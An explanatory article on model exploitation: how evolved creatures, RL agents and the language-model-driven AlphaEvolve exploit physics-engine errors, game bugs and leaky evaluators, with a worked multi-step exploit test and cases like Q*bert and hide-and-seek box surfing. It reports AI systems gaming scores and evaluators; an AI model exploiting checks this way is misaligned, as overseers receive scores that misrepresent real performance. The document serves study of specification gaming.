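# How planners and evolved agents exploit simulator bugs and learned-model errors over many steps

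## Simulators, learned models and what counts as a multi-step exploit

Engineers often let a computer search for a way to play a game, make a robot walk or speed up a production line, instead of programming the behaviour themselves. Trials on real machines are slow and some cause damage, so most of the search takes place in software. The software may be a simulator, which is a hand-written program that computes what follows each action, such as a physics engine or a game emulator. It may also be a learned model (or world model), usually a neural network, which predicts what follows each action from recorded experience. Both are approximations, and a search that tries enough behaviours sometimes settles on one that scores well only because the software is wrong. Researchers call this model exploitation. Often the gain comes from the sequence of actions, and no single action looks unusual.

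### States, actions and horizons

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour by collecting rewards. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ibarz, Tan and colleagues, 2020) explains these terms informally for robots, but a much simpler machine is enough to illustrate them here.

A delivery cart on a straight track can illustrate the basic terms. Its *state* is everything that affects what happens next, which here is only the square it occupies. Its *actions* are moving one square left, moving one square right, and waiting. The *dynamics*, which a simulator computes or a learned model predicts, determine which state follows each action. A *reward* is a number that comes with each step. The cart gets 2 points for reaching a small parcel one square left of the start, 10 points for reaching a large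 parcel four squares right of the start, and nothing otherwise. A run ends when the cart reaches either parcel. A *policy* is a rule that chooses an action in every state, such as "always go right", and a *rollout* is one simulated or imagined run of a policy or an action sequence.

The total reward of a rollout is its return. Most methods shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. Going left earns 2 at once. Going right earns 10 three steps later, which adds 10γ³ to the return, or 7.29 when γ = 0.9 and only 1.25 when γ = 0.5. The cart therefore goes right when γ = 0.9 and left when γ = 0.5. The *horizon* is the number of future steps that count. For a discounted return, the usual measure is the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is ten steps for γ = 0.9 and two for γ = 0.5.

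When the discount factor γ is 0, only the immediate reward counts. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, equate this with a horizon of one. The theoretical paper *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) points out that the value of a policy then does not depend on the dynamics at all. An agent that ignores what comes next cannot be harmed by a false prediction about it, so all the exploits discussed below require some looking ahead.

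Any behaviour that a search finds in a simulator or learned model has a model return, which it earns there, and a true return, which it earns in the environment that matters.

### Three ways of searching

A planner compares possible action sequences before it acts. With three possible actions at each of four steps, the cart has 81 sequences, and a planner can run every one through the model and carry out the best. Real problems have far too many sequences for that, so practical planners sample some of them. Many carry out only the beginning of the best plan they find, then plan again from the resulting state.

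Reinforcement learning does more of the computation earlier, during training, and produces a policy that needs no search when it acts. *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization* (Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues, 2018) describes the standard loop for a learned model. The program runs the current policy in the real environment, records what happens, and trains a neural network on this record to predict how each action changes the state. It then runs the policy inside the network and adjusts it to raise the return of these imagined rollouts. When the return stops improving, the loop starts again with fresh real data. The loop is vulnerable because the policy is both trained and scored on the network's predictions. A hand-written simulator doesn't have to be fitted to data, but the policy is still trained and scored in the same simulator.

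Evolutionary search keeps a population of candidates, scores each with a *fitness function*, copies the best with random changes and repeats. It doesn't need to look ahead or use a learning rule. In 1994, the computer artist and researcher Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks. He typically kept 300 at a time and let the best fifth survive each round, for 50 to 100 rounds. Each creature is selected on a single score for its whole trial, regardless of how it achieved that score.

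All three methods see the model return and nothing else, unless someone interrupts them with a test in the real environment.

### Three failures that look alike

When a search returns an absurd result, the fault may be in the computed consequences of actions, the rules, or the reward. People who describe these cases often don't distinguish between the three.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of first-hand anecdotes from researchers who work with evolutionary search, includes a case of wrong consequences. William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using the physicists' own well-vetted energy model as the fitness function. The search put all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists patched the model, but the next run broke a different physical law, and they ended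 the collaboration. Low energy was the right goal, but the model miscalculated which arrangements had it.

Rules can also work as written and still allow something nobody intended. In 1997 a class at the University of Texas at Austin held a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. One evolved player won many games by opening with an extremely distant move. The opposing programs enlarged their stored boards to include it, ran out of memory and forfeited. Lehman and colleagues list this case under software bugs, which accurately describes the opponents' code, but the game itself worked correctly because a distant square is a legal move on an infinite board.

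Sims's creatures are the standard illustration of a reward that measures the wrong thing. He wanted them to crawl or walk, and he scored each one by its average ground velocity over ten simulated seconds. Instead, they evolved to be tall and rigid and fell over, and some added a somersault to carry the motion further. The simulated physics was correct. A rigid pole of height *h* metres that topples about its foot moves its centre *h*/2 metres sideways, which averages *h*/20 metres per second over ten seconds, so a creature twice as tall scores twice as well without walking. Sims fixed this by letting each creature collapse and settle before the ten seconds began.

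Such repairs do not always work. In later experiments that Lehman and colleagues also report, Peter Krcah bred creatures to jump and scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some became static towers instead. He then scored them by the height reached by whichever block had started lowest, and some creatures' scores rose nearly tenfold. These creatures had a heavy head on a long thin pole. They kicked the foot of the pole, which was their lowest block, off the ground and toppled head first, swinging the foot high into the air.

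*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to that collection, adds cases from reinforcement learning. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent circled a lagoon and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared, scoring about 20 percent higher than human players without ever finishing the race. In the battle game StarCraft II, agents rewarded for damage let their opponents' shields regenerate so they could damage the shields again. The targets and shields worked as the games' designers intended. The lagoon case still shows that the fault need not lie in the reward formula alone, because the same points would have encouraged racing on a course where the targets did not reappear.

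One way to tell the failures apart is to ask whether the same behavior would still score well in an environment with perfect physics. A tall creature built of real blocks would score just as well by falling over, because model return and true return agree but neither measures walking. The stacked carbon atoms would score nothing. Games complicate the comparison because the game program is usually the environment that matters, and there is no outside world to check it against. A game's behavior can be wrong only in the sense that it differs from what the programmers intended.

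Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) don't draw these distinctions. In *Specification gaming*, they use the phrase for any behaviour that satisfies the letter of an objective but misses its purpose. They count the training environment as part of the specification, so the term covers both the lagoon boat and a simulated walker that hooked its legs together and slid along the ground because of a simulator bug, since the walker's designers had assumed something false about the physics. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives some formal support for grouping these cases. It contains a proof that every instance of model exploitation can be restated as an instance of a misleading reward, although the reverse does not hold. The broad term is useful for asking whether the designers got what they wanted, but less useful for deciding what to repair, because a better physics engine would stop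 the sliding but not the falling.

### A test for multi-step exploits

Farquhar and colleagues, who study misleading rewards, call a case multi-step when at least two of the steps were "jointly necessary but individually insufficient" for the return. In one of their test environments an agent blocks a camera and then scores twice with its blocks. Their criterion carries over to simulator errors, with one addition for behaviour that looks innocent. An exploit is multi-step if it meets three conditions:

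- each action is legal and common in ordinary behaviour;
- the payoff depends on the order of the actions or on their accumulation;
- leaving out a necessary step removes the payoff.

The test can be applied to an invented example in which the delivery cart has a battery, a single driving speed and a shelf of parcels along the track. Its five actions are now to accelerate, brake, pick up, put down and wait. Accelerating from rest uses 10 units of charge, and braking to a halt recovers 7. The reward is the change in charge. The simulator's one error is that it records the cart's speed when the cart picks up a parcel and restores that speed when the cart puts the parcel down.

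| Step | Action | Charge in the simulator | Charge in reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accelerate | −10 | −10 |
| 2 | Pick up a parcel in passing | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Brake to a halt | +7 | +7 |
| 4 | Put the parcel down | 0, and the cart is moving again | 0 |
| 5 | Brake | +7 | 0 |
| | Total | +4 | −3 |

A working cart routinely does each of these things. Without the acceleration, the total in the simulator is 0, and without any one of the other four steps it is −3. Order also matters. If the cart puts the parcel down before it first brakes, the simulator writes back the speed the cart already has, and the total is again −3. The sequence therefore meets all three conditions. The gain also accumulates, since a hundred repetitions along the shelf gain 400 units in the simulator and would lose 300 in reality.

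The example also shows how search depth matters. Of the 3,125 sequences of five actions, only one makes a profit. A planner that looks four steps ahead finds nothing better than standing still, while one that checks every five-step sequence will find the exploit. Stronger discounting can also make the exploit unprofitable. The exploit's discounted return is −10 + 7γ² + 7γ⁴, which is about +0.3 when γ = 0.9 and about −2.7 when γ = 0.8.

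Whether an exploit is multi-step doesn't depend on where the fault lies. The StarCraft agents' cycle of attacking, waiting and attacking again has the structure of a multi-step exploit, but it exploits the reward. The tic-tac-toe opening fails the test because it is a single, very odd move, and the carbon atoms fail because they involve no sequence of actions. "Common in ordinary behaviour" is a matter of degree. The anecdotes in the literature also tend to describe a mechanism without reporting the effect of removing one step, so applying the test to them involves some inference. The condition is still worth keeping, because a check that examines actions one at a time would pass every row of the table.

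### From model bias to model exploitation

The problem is older than its name. In 1996 Schneider, in *Exploiting Model Uncertainty Estimates for Safe Dynamic Control Learning*, worked on a simulated cart that had to move quickly to a new position while balancing a pole. He fitted a model to 50 data points and computed the best policy as though the model were correct. The policy worked from a starting distance of 12 units and crashed from farther out, because the best path according to the model ran far from the data behind it. ("Exploiting" in his title means something else, making use of the model's own estimates of its uncertainty.)

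Kurutach and colleagues cite work from this period for the older term, *model bias*, which names a defect of the model. Later terms describe what an optimizer does with that defect. Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018), building on a 2015 paper by Nan Jiang and colleagues, use the term *planner overfitting* in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They compare it to overfitting in statistics, where a very flexible curve fitted to a few points predicts new points badly. Similarly, a plan fitted too closely to a learned model does badly in the world, and a planner with fewer policies to choose from may do better.

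Kurutach and colleagues only partly accept the comparison with overfitting. The usual safeguards against overfitting assume that new cases will resemble the old ones, but policy optimization steers towards the states where data are scarce and the model is inaccurate. This seems the more important observation, because it means the search itself is a cause of the errors it encounters.

According to *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, the term "model exploitation" took hold after two papers. In *World Models* (2018), David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber described an agent that moved so that the monsters in its learned game never shot a fireball, and warned that a learned model is "exploitable by the controller". *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) used "model exploitation" as an established term for what its method should prevent. Ibarz and colleagues define it perhaps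 most plainly, as the optimizer finding the places where the model is "erroneously optimistic". Engineers who move controllers from hand-written simulators to physical robots know the same failure as part of the *sim-to-real gap*.

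## Physics-engine errors that evolved creatures turned into motion

A physics engine is the part of a simulator that computes how bodies move under forces. Real motion is continuous, but an engine advances in short time steps, typically thousandths or hundredths of a second long. At each step it adds up the forces on every body, works out the accelerations and moves each body to its calculated position one step later. Most of the errors in this section arise because the engine computes nothing between steps. These errors rarely matter in an animation, but they do when an evolutionary search scores creatures on speed or height, because a creature whose movements happen to accumulate the errors into a higher score leaves more offspring.

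### How a time step can add energy

The simplest way to take a step, the explicit Euler method, treats velocity and acceleration as constant until the next step. A weight on a spring shows what goes wrong. Let *x* be its distance from the rest position, *v* its velocity and ω its angular frequency, which is 2π divided by the time of one full swing. For a step of length *h*, the method computes

*x*′ = *x* + *hv* and *v*′ = *v* − *h*ω²*x*.

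Per unit of mass, the weight has energy *E* = ½(*v*² + ω²*x*²), and without friction a real weight keeps that energy for ever. If the two new values go into the same formula, the mixed terms cancel and leave

*E*′ = (1 + (ω*h*)²) *E*.

Every step therefore adds energy, wherever the weight is. With ω*h* = 0.1, the gain is 1 percent per step. It compounds to about 170 percent after 100 steps, which is just over one and a half swings.

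The energy error is also much larger when the weight swings faster. With steps of a hundredth of a second, a ten-second trial has 1,000 steps. A weight that takes about six seconds per swing (ω = 1) ends the trial with 1.1 times its initial energy, while one that swings ten times as fast ends with about 21,000 times its initial energy. If drag from water removed a tenth of the energy every second, the slow weight would lose energy almost as it should. The fast one would still gain energy, because the error multiplies its energy by 2.7 every second. A search that rewards speed in such an engine therefore favours fast, repetitive movement.

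The spring is only an illustration, but the first simulator Karl Sims used for his block creatures did rely on a simple Euler method, according to Lehman and colleagues. It worked well for typical motion, but errors could accumulate when parts moved faster. When Sims bred creatures to swim, some reached unrealistic speeds by quickly twitching small body parts. In the system he later published, a joint's strength depended on the cross-section of the larger of the two parts it connected. If the early version had the same rule, a small part attached to a big block had a strong joint and little mass to move, which would explain why the creatures twitched their small parts.

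The swimmers fit the previous section's test for multi-step exploits fairly well. Bending a joint is legal and ordinary, a single twitch presumably gains very little, and the speed builds up over many twitches. The only doubtful condition is that each action be common in ordinary behaviour, since real swimmers do not twitch constantly.

Fixing this kind of energy leak takes little computation. If the engine computes the new velocity and then uses it to find the new position, the energy in the spring example (with ω*h* = 0.1) oscillates by about 5 percent but doesn't grow. Sims's published simulator used a more elaborate rule, a Runge–Kutta method that estimates its error at each step and adjusts the step length accordingly.

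### When the engine pushes bodies apart

Unlike real solid bodies, simulated ones can overlap. For example, a foot may be just above the ground at one step and just below it at the next. When the engine detects an overlap, it corrects the error with either a sudden change of velocity or a spring-like force that grows with the depth of the overlap.

The correction can also create energy. A foot that sinks into a real spring slows down, and the spring can return only the energy the foot lost. A simulated foot can jump from above the surface to a depth *d* in one time step without slowing down, yet a spring of stiffness *k* compressed to that depth holds the energy ½*kd*². The depth is at most the foot's speed times the length of the time step, so this extra energy can grow with the square of that length, up to a hundredfold for a time step ten times as long. How much of it becomes motion depends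 on how the engine computes the push.

Sims's jumpers threw themselves into the air by bringing the corners of two of their body parts together in a way that triggered an error in the collision code. Several joints have to move in coordination to produce that contact, but the jump comes from a single collision. This makes it a weaker example of a multi-step exploit than the swimmers, and a check on individual contacts might have caught it.

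After Sims patched these faults, his creatures evolved many other ways of moving that obeyed the simulated physics. His video *Evolved Virtual Creatures* (1994) shows them swimming, jumping, following and competing. He concluded that evolving creatures would inevitably find any energy leak, even one caused by rounding. He thought breeding creatures was an amusing way to debug a simulator, but not necessarily the most practical one. Lehman and colleagues are more positive and describe such exploits as efficient debugging, but that seems right only when the result is absurd enough for someone to notice.

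Nick Cheney and colleagues later evolved soft robots built from small cells. Some cells contracted like muscles, and others were stiff or soft supporting material. To save computing time, their simulator used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells, on the rule of thumb that these robots were more stable. Evolution could therefore change the accuracy of the physics by changing the number of cells.

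Over the generations, the robots shrank to a few cells and their time steps grew longer. Their lowest cells could then sink into the ground between steps, before the engine detected a collision. The engine pushed these cells up and out, and the energy from the pushes made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the ground.

This exploit combines a small body with repeated contact with the ground. The small body is legal and does nothing by itself, and every walking robot touches the ground. The same contact would have been nearly harmless on a larger robot simulated with a short time step. Each contact pushes the robot only slightly, but many pushes add up to the distance it travels. Someone who inspected the robot's design, or any single contact, would have had little reason to object.

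Cheney's team increased the damping on contact with the ground, raised the minimum size of a robot and adjusted the time-step calculation so that cells sank into the ground less. Only the last change addresses the cause directly, while the other two make the error harder to trigger or less useful. Sims's published simulator had avoided the problem by shortening the step whenever a new overlap exceeded a tolerance. Because the step depended on the overlap itself rather than on an estimate based on body size, a creature would have gained nothing by shrinking.

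Other robots from Cheney's system look much more like animals. One crawled like an inchworm, using separate regions of muscle that contracted in opposition, as biceps and triceps do. Another had long, thin legs supported by stiff, bone-like material and moved roughly like a galloping horse.

In the 2005 video game NERO (NeuroEvolving Robotic Operatives), players train robots that evolve while the game runs, and the game encourages players to put up walls so that the robots learn to go around them. During development, the robots consistently evolved a wiggle that carried them straight up the walls by exploiting a little-known bug in Torque, the commercial engine the game ran on. After the developers fixed the bug, the robots walked around the walls.

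The anecdote doesn't include the cause of the bug. One possible cause, though this is a guess, is a collision error that pushed the creature slightly upward each time it touched the wall, so that wiggling gained height bit by bit. If so, the wiggle is a multi-step exploit like that of the drifting robots. Researchers who repeated Sims's work on ordinary PCs also ran into the limits of ready-made engines. *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies* describes one such re-implementation, and one of its stated purposes is to warn about the deficiencies of off-the-shelf physics engines and the pitfalls of using them.

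Strange, repetitive movement does not by itself prove that a search has exploited an error. In 1996 David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen were evolving neural networks to steer a simulated robot arm, the OSCAR-6, towards points in the air. A change to the simulator introduced a bug that disabled the arm's main motor, and evolution then took five times as long. The arm slowly turned its elbow away from the target and then whipped it back, so that inertia swung the whole robot round, and it repeated this until it reached the target. On a screen this would have looked as suspicious as the wiggle in NERO, but the bug had made the task harder, and the whipping movement was a legitimate way to do without the motor.

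### Faults that need no sequence

Evolution exploits other simulator errors at once. In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved control software for the gear that brings aircraft to a halt when they land on a carrier. An incoming aircraft hooks onto a cable attached to two drums, and the software varies the pressure on the drums to stop it quickly but gently. Feldt expected this to take many generations, but evolution almost immediately produced nearly perfect controllers, which apparently stopped even heavy bombers with great efficiency.

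He could find no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he suspected the simulator. The controllers were producing an enormous force, too large for the computer to store, and such a number can wrap around to zero. A 16-bit counter, for example, holds values up to 65,535, and adding 1 to that gives 0. The simulator sometimes recorded zero force where the aircraft's hook met the cable. Zero force meant no stress on the aircraft, the cable or the pilot, and therefore a perfect score. (Lehman and colleagues call this a floating-point overflow. In the usual floating-point formats a number that is too large becomes infinity, so the value probably passed through an integer at some point.)

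Feldt's controllers do not meet the test for a multi-step exploit. Although the controller acts throughout the landing, the payoff depends on one extreme value rather than a combination of ordinary ones. The superposed carbon atoms from the previous section also depended on one extreme value, a distance of zero.

A limit on the permitted force would have exposed Feldt's controllers, and a minimum distance between atoms would have ruled out the superposition. Such limits would not have stopped Sims's swimmers or Cheney's robots, which could stay within the permitted range at every step. To catch those, a programmer has to compare totals, such as the work a creature's muscles have done and the energy it has gained. That check is harder to write because friction, drag and collisions all legitimately change the total.

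A patch for a one-shot fault isn't always enough either, as the physicists in the carbon case found. In the Sims, Cheney and NERO cases, the evolved agents moved in ordinary ways once the repairs were complete. One possible reason is that the search could find swimming, crawling and walking around a wall, and these earned good scores. If a search can't find a good solution that doesn't exploit an error, it may just find another error after each repair.

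### How much the anecdotes prove

Nearly all of these cases come from the collection by Lehman and colleagues. The organizers asked for submissions on digital-evolution mailing lists, received more than 90, and presented 27 of them as "greatest hits" in the 2018 version. The accounts are first-hand, and the organizers describe the collection as fact-checked. It is good evidence that evolutionary search has exploited simulator errors in unrelated projects since the early 1990s.

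The anecdotes collected by Lehman and colleagues don't show how often evolution exploits physics-engine errors. Nobody counted the runs in which evolution found no exploit, and people with an amusing story were more likely to answer the call for anecdotes. Exploits are also underreported, because papers usually describe only the final, successful experiments and leave out faults that someone fixed along the way. Lehman and colleagues suggest a survey to measure how often researchers are surprised, but note that it would still rely on self-reports.

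Researchers who rely on surprise to find exploits are also likely to miss the ones that matter most here. They would notice a creature that flies through the water or climbs a wall, but not one that swims plausibly and gets 5 percent of its speed from integration error. No one would have submitted that creature, so the collection probably over-represents spectacular failures and leaves out subtle ones. Lehman and colleagues sensibly advise researchers to look at their simulated solutions regularly, but this catches only visible exploits.

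The physics anecdotes also give little experimental detail. None includes a measurement of how much each movement contributed, or a run with one movement removed to see whether the payoff vanished. The mechanisms are plausible, and the patches support them because the behaviour stopped when the programmers changed the suspected code. However, Cheney's team changed three things, and the account does not separate their effects.

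### Evolution driven by a language model

Sims's method changed creatures at random. In AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, the candidates are computer programs, and a large language model writes the variations. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied it to 67 mathematics problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*. For each problem, the user supplies the fitness function, here called an evaluator. It is fixed code that runs a program and scores the result. The language model then rewrites some of the better programs.

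In the mode the team used most, each program is itself a search procedure that has a fixed time, for example 100 seconds, to improve on the best mathematical object found so far. Each program may try millions of candidates, so a few thousand calls to the language model can lead to a very large amount of optimization.

Such an evaluator often replaces something continuous with a finite number of computed values, as a physics engine does, although it doesn't simulate motion. Its results can therefore differ from the true ones in a similar way. The first problem the team tried concerns how much a function must overlap with shifted copies of itself. The score was the smallest overlap for any shift between 0 and 1, divided by the square of the function's total area. Mathematicians had already proved that no function can score above 0.411. The team let AlphaEvolve propose any function, and every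 time it eventually produced a highly irregular one that exploited the numerical integration and received an "impossibly high" score.

For example, suppose a program estimates an area by sampling a function every hundredth of a unit, and the function equals 1 at exactly those points and 0 everywhere else. The program computes an area of 1 for each unit of length, but the true area is 0. The team's actual functions were presumably less crude. Georgiev and colleagues blame their own inexperience and write that they would now allow only bounded step functions with steps of fixed size, which had worked well on related problems and whose areas can be found by simple addition.

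An irregular function of this kind is a single odd object, like the superposed atoms. Another of the team's problems produced something closer to a multi-step exploit. A graph here is a set of points, some of them joined by lines. Beyond a certain density of lines, adding more forces the graph to contain more triangles. The task was to find the lowest possible share of triangles for every share of lines. AlphaEvolve proposed 100 graphs, and the evaluator plotted each as a dot, connected neighbouring dots with straight lines and measured the area underneath, giving better scores for smaller areas.

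The area soon fell below the true minimum. The known optimal curve bulges upward in places, so a straight line between two dots on it can pass below the curve, through combinations that no graph can have. AlphaEvolve had spaced its dots so that the lines cut off as much of these bulges as possible. The false gain came only from this spacing. Each graph was legitimate, so checking them one by one would not have revealed the problem. The graphs have no order in time, so the test for multi-step exploits applies only by analogy.

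To fix the score, the team replaced its guesses about the curve between the dots with lines that could never pass below the curve. They drew these lines from each dot using a theorem that limits how steeply the true curve can rise. The new score could overstate the area but not understate it, and AlphaEvolve then converged to the correct solution.

The team took similar care with the moving sofa problem, which is to find the largest shape that can get around a right-angled corner in a corridor one unit wide. AlphaEvolve proposed a path as a list of shifts and turns, and the evaluator cut away every part of the shape that would leave the corridor. An evaluator that checked only the listed positions could miss a collision between two of them, just as Cheney's simulator missed the ground. For a three-dimensional version, the team broke the path into very small movements and counted only the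 parts of the shape that provably stayed inside throughout. AlphaEvolve found a shape with a volume of at least 1.81, compared with about 1.77 for the better of two earlier candidates. On the flat version, it came within 0.02 percent of the known optimum.

Georgiev and colleagues describe a general "cheating phenomenon" in their experiments and name "leaky" evaluators as one cause. Their paper is in one way better evidence than a collection of anecdotes, because they set out to report every problem they tried, including the failures. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve improved slightly on the best known result for 23 of the 67 problems and matched it for 36. The paper doesn't count the problems on which an exploit appeared, so it can't be used to calculate how often exploits occurred. It does show that a search that exploited faulty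 evaluators could also produce real advances when the evaluators were sound.

A sound evaluator takes longer to run. For one problem the team compared a fast floating-point evaluator, which they call leaky, with a slower and more reliable one that used exact fractions. Cheney's simulator also traded reliability for speed when it took longer steps for small robots. Someone still has to decide where an approximation is safe, even when a language model writes the candidates. In *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), another study that uses AlphaEvolve, the mathematician has to design evaluators "whose scores genuinely reflect the intended mathematics".

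## Game exploits built from ordinary moves

A search has fewer ways to exploit errors in a video game than in a physics engine. Feldt's landing controllers could set an absurdly large force, but a joystick has no extreme setting, and every position is legal. To exploit a bug in a game, a search usually has to combine ordinary moves in an order or at a moment that the programmers did not foresee. Researchers have described such combinations in two Atari games and in a simulated game of hide-and-seek.

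### Q\*bert and the level that did not end

In Q\*bert, the player hops a character around a pyramid of cubes. Each landing changes a cube's colour, and the player has to change them all without being caught by an enemy. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) used the game as one of eight Atari games to test an evolution strategy, a simple kind of evolutionary search that dates from the 1970s.

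Their policy was a neural network with about 1.7 million adjustable numbers, which received images of the screen and chose joystick moves. In each round the program made 798 offspring by adding random noise to all of these numbers, and each offspring played one game. The program then ranked them by score and moved the policy towards the best 50:

θ′ = θ + σ(*w*₁ε₁ + *w*₂ε₂ + … + *w*₅₀ε₅₀).

Here θ is the network's parameters, ε₁ is the noise that produced the highest scorer, σ sets the size of the changes, and the weights *w* shrink from first place to fiftieth. If the weights add up to 1, first place gets about 8 percent of the total. Only the ranking counts, so an offspring that wins its round with a million points gets no more weight than one that wins by ten points. Offspring presumably have to trigger a bug in round after round before the policy comes to rely on it.

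The team made three training runs, each on 400 processors for ten hours. They label the result "5 hours", because 800 processors would have needed half the time, and they label an earlier snapshot "1 hour" on the same basis. A game continued until the character had lost all its lives or the policy had made 25,000 decisions. Each trained policy then played 30 evaluation games, with these mean scores and spreads:

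| Training run, ranked by score | "1 hour" | "5 hours" |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 8,000 ± 0 | 263,242 ± 433,050 |
| Second | 6,625 ± 0 | 16,673 ± 6 |
| Third | 5,850 ± 0 | 5,137 ± 4,094 |

The best Q\*bert policy after "5 hours" had found a bug. It completed the first level and then kept hopping from cube to cube, seemingly at random. The platforms began to blink and the score climbed rapidly, reaching nearly a million points by the time limit, but the game did not advance to the second level. Chrabaszcz and colleagues write that they do not know why this happened. In BBC News' *AI finds novel way to beat classic Q\*bert Atari video game*, Warren Davis, who worked on the original arcade game, says the behaviour "certainly doesn't look right". He was not familiar with the Atari version's code, but he doubted that the arcade machine would do the same.

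The spread exceeds the mean because the policy found the bug in only 8 of the 30 evaluation games and scored low in the other 22. Eight scores of about 970,000 and 22 of about 5,000 would give almost exactly the published mean and spread. The same network played all 30 games and always chose the move it rated highest. The games differed in how long the character stood idle at the start, which could be up to 30 steps, and this short delay was apparently enough to determine whether the bug appeared.

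The exploit meets the test for multi-step exploits because each hop is legal and common, and the payoff depends on finishing the level first. Nobody removed individual hops to see which mattered. The 22 failures are weak evidence that some did, since the same policy got no payoff when its timing was slightly different.

There is only thin evidence that a larger optimization budget caused the jump from 8,000 to 263,242. The team ranked the runs separately at each time, so the run that led with 8,000 may not be the one that found the bug. One success in three runs is also compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 1 and 90 percent. In three more runs of the same length with a different evolution strategy, the best mean score was 12,775, which gives no sign of the bug.

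### Trading lives for points

Evolution also found a way to score in Q\*bert without using a bug. After collecting some points, the character stopped trying to complete the level and waited for an enemy that follows it around. When the enemy was right beside it, the character jumped off the pyramid, and the enemy jumped after it and died too. The character lost a life, but killing the enemy earned enough points to gain an extra one, so the character kept repeating the cycle.

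This exploit is useful only if the search counts points across several lives. If training ended each game at the first death, a policy could collect points for at most one kill, and the extra life would be worthless. If the game continues, ten cycles earn points for ten kills. Chrabaszcz and colleagues let games continue after a death so that the search could find strategies that span lives.

*Implementing the Deep Q-Network* (2017), a study of how to reproduce a well-known Atari learner from 2015, explains that the original training instead treated every lost life as the end of an episode, which in effect trained the learner to avoid dying above all else. The study calls this rule reasonable because it is hard to imagine a game in which losing a life is the best policy, but Q\*bert can apparently be such a game if only points matter.

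The Freiburg team also left the game's points unchanged. Some reinforcement learners cap each reward, often at a single point, so that the same settings work for many games. Under such a cap, killing an enemy would earn no more than any other scoring move, and the trade would probably have been much less attractive.

The rules for deaths, kills and extra lives all worked as written, so the fault here is in what the score rewards. Trading lives doesn't always help an agent. *First return, then explore* (2020) reports that agents trained with a method called Go-Explore sacrificed lives to get past hazards in Montezuma's Revenge, another Atari game. They often reached the end of the level on their last life, and a bug in the emulator, the program that imitates the Atari console, then stopped them from going further.

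### Hide-and-seek and the surfing seekers

Competition gives each side in a game a reason to look for faults that would otherwise bring no gain. In *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a physics engine. Each team had one to three members, and the arena contained walls, movable boxes and two ramps. Agents could move, grab nearby objects, or lock objects so the other team could not shift them.

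A game lasted 240 steps. For the first 96, the seekers could not move and no agent received a reward. At each of the remaining 144 steps, the hiders received +1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker saw any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. The agents received no reward for touching a box or a ramp.

The hiders therefore had to work for a reward that came much later. The discount factor was 0.998, which gives an effective horizon of 500 steps, so at step 10 a point to be earned at step 97 still counted for 84 percent of its value. With a discount factor of 0.9, it would have counted for about 0.01 percent, and the hiders would have had little reason to learn to build a shelter early.

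The two teams learned by playing against each other, and their behaviour changed in six stages. The figure for the last stage comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*.

| Stage | Games played | New behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | from the start | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| 2 | about 25 million | Hiders build forts from boxes and lock them in place |
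| 3 | about 100 million | Seekers drag a ramp to the fort and jump in |
| 4 | about 110 million | Hiders drag the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them |
| 5 | about 380 million | Seekers "surf" to the fort on top of a box |
| 6 | about 458 million | Hiders lock all the boxes before they build |

The researchers expected the fourth stage to be the last, because the seekers seemed to have no way into the fort. The boxes were too high to climb without a ramp, and the hiders had locked the ramps far from the fort. In the fifth stage, a seeker dragged a box to one of the locked ramps, walked up the ramp and stepped onto the box. Still holding the box, the seeker rode it across the arena to the fort and jumped inside.

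Surfing worked because an agent moved by applying a force to its own body, and the movement rule did not require the agent to be on the ground. Grabbing the box bound the agent to it, so the force moved both. This did not require an error in the physics engine, because an outside force on one of two connected bodies should move both.

Real robots could not surf on a box this way, because a robot standing on a box can push only against the box, and the force that moves the robot forwards pushes the box backwards. Surfing therefore counts as model exploitation if the simulation is meant to represent the physical world, since its prediction is false. In a game with its own rules, surfing is just a clever use of one of them. Baker and colleagues list it among "small inaccuracies in the design of the environment".

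This exploit is also the clearest multi-step case here. Dragging a box, climbing a ramp and moving while holding something were routine by then. The seeker has to bring the box to the ramp before climbing, and it needs both the ramp and its grip on the box to reach the fort this way.

### How much search did surfing take?

The movement rule stayed the same throughout training, but the hiders kept changing, so the total of 380 million games doesn't measure how much search the exploit required. Until about 110 million games, the seekers could take a ramp to the fort and would have gained little from surfing. At most 270 million games were therefore against hiders who made surfing worthwhile, and those hiders were still improving. Freezing the hiders at the fourth stage and giving new seekers different amounts of training against them would provide a better measurement.

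Baker and colleagues varied the batch size, which is the amount of experience used for each update of the policy. Their standard batch held 64,000 short stretches of play, each ten steps long. With batches of 32,000, the agents needed about as many games to reach the fourth stage, but with 16,000 or 8,000 they did not reach it. OpenAI specifies that they failed within "the allotted number of episodes", so a longer run might have succeeded. The comparison ends at the stage before surfing. It is relevant to surfing only indirectly, in that seekers have little reason to surf until the hiders lock the ramps away.

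The team trained agents in seven versions of the game that differed in how much varied from one game to the next, with the batch size held constant. All six stages appeared in the three versions with randomly placed walls, but agents got no further than the second or fourth stage in the four versions without walls. Nothing suggests that the movement rule differed between versions. Agents can evidently play hundreds of millions of games without exploiting a simulator fault if nothing in the game leads them towards it.

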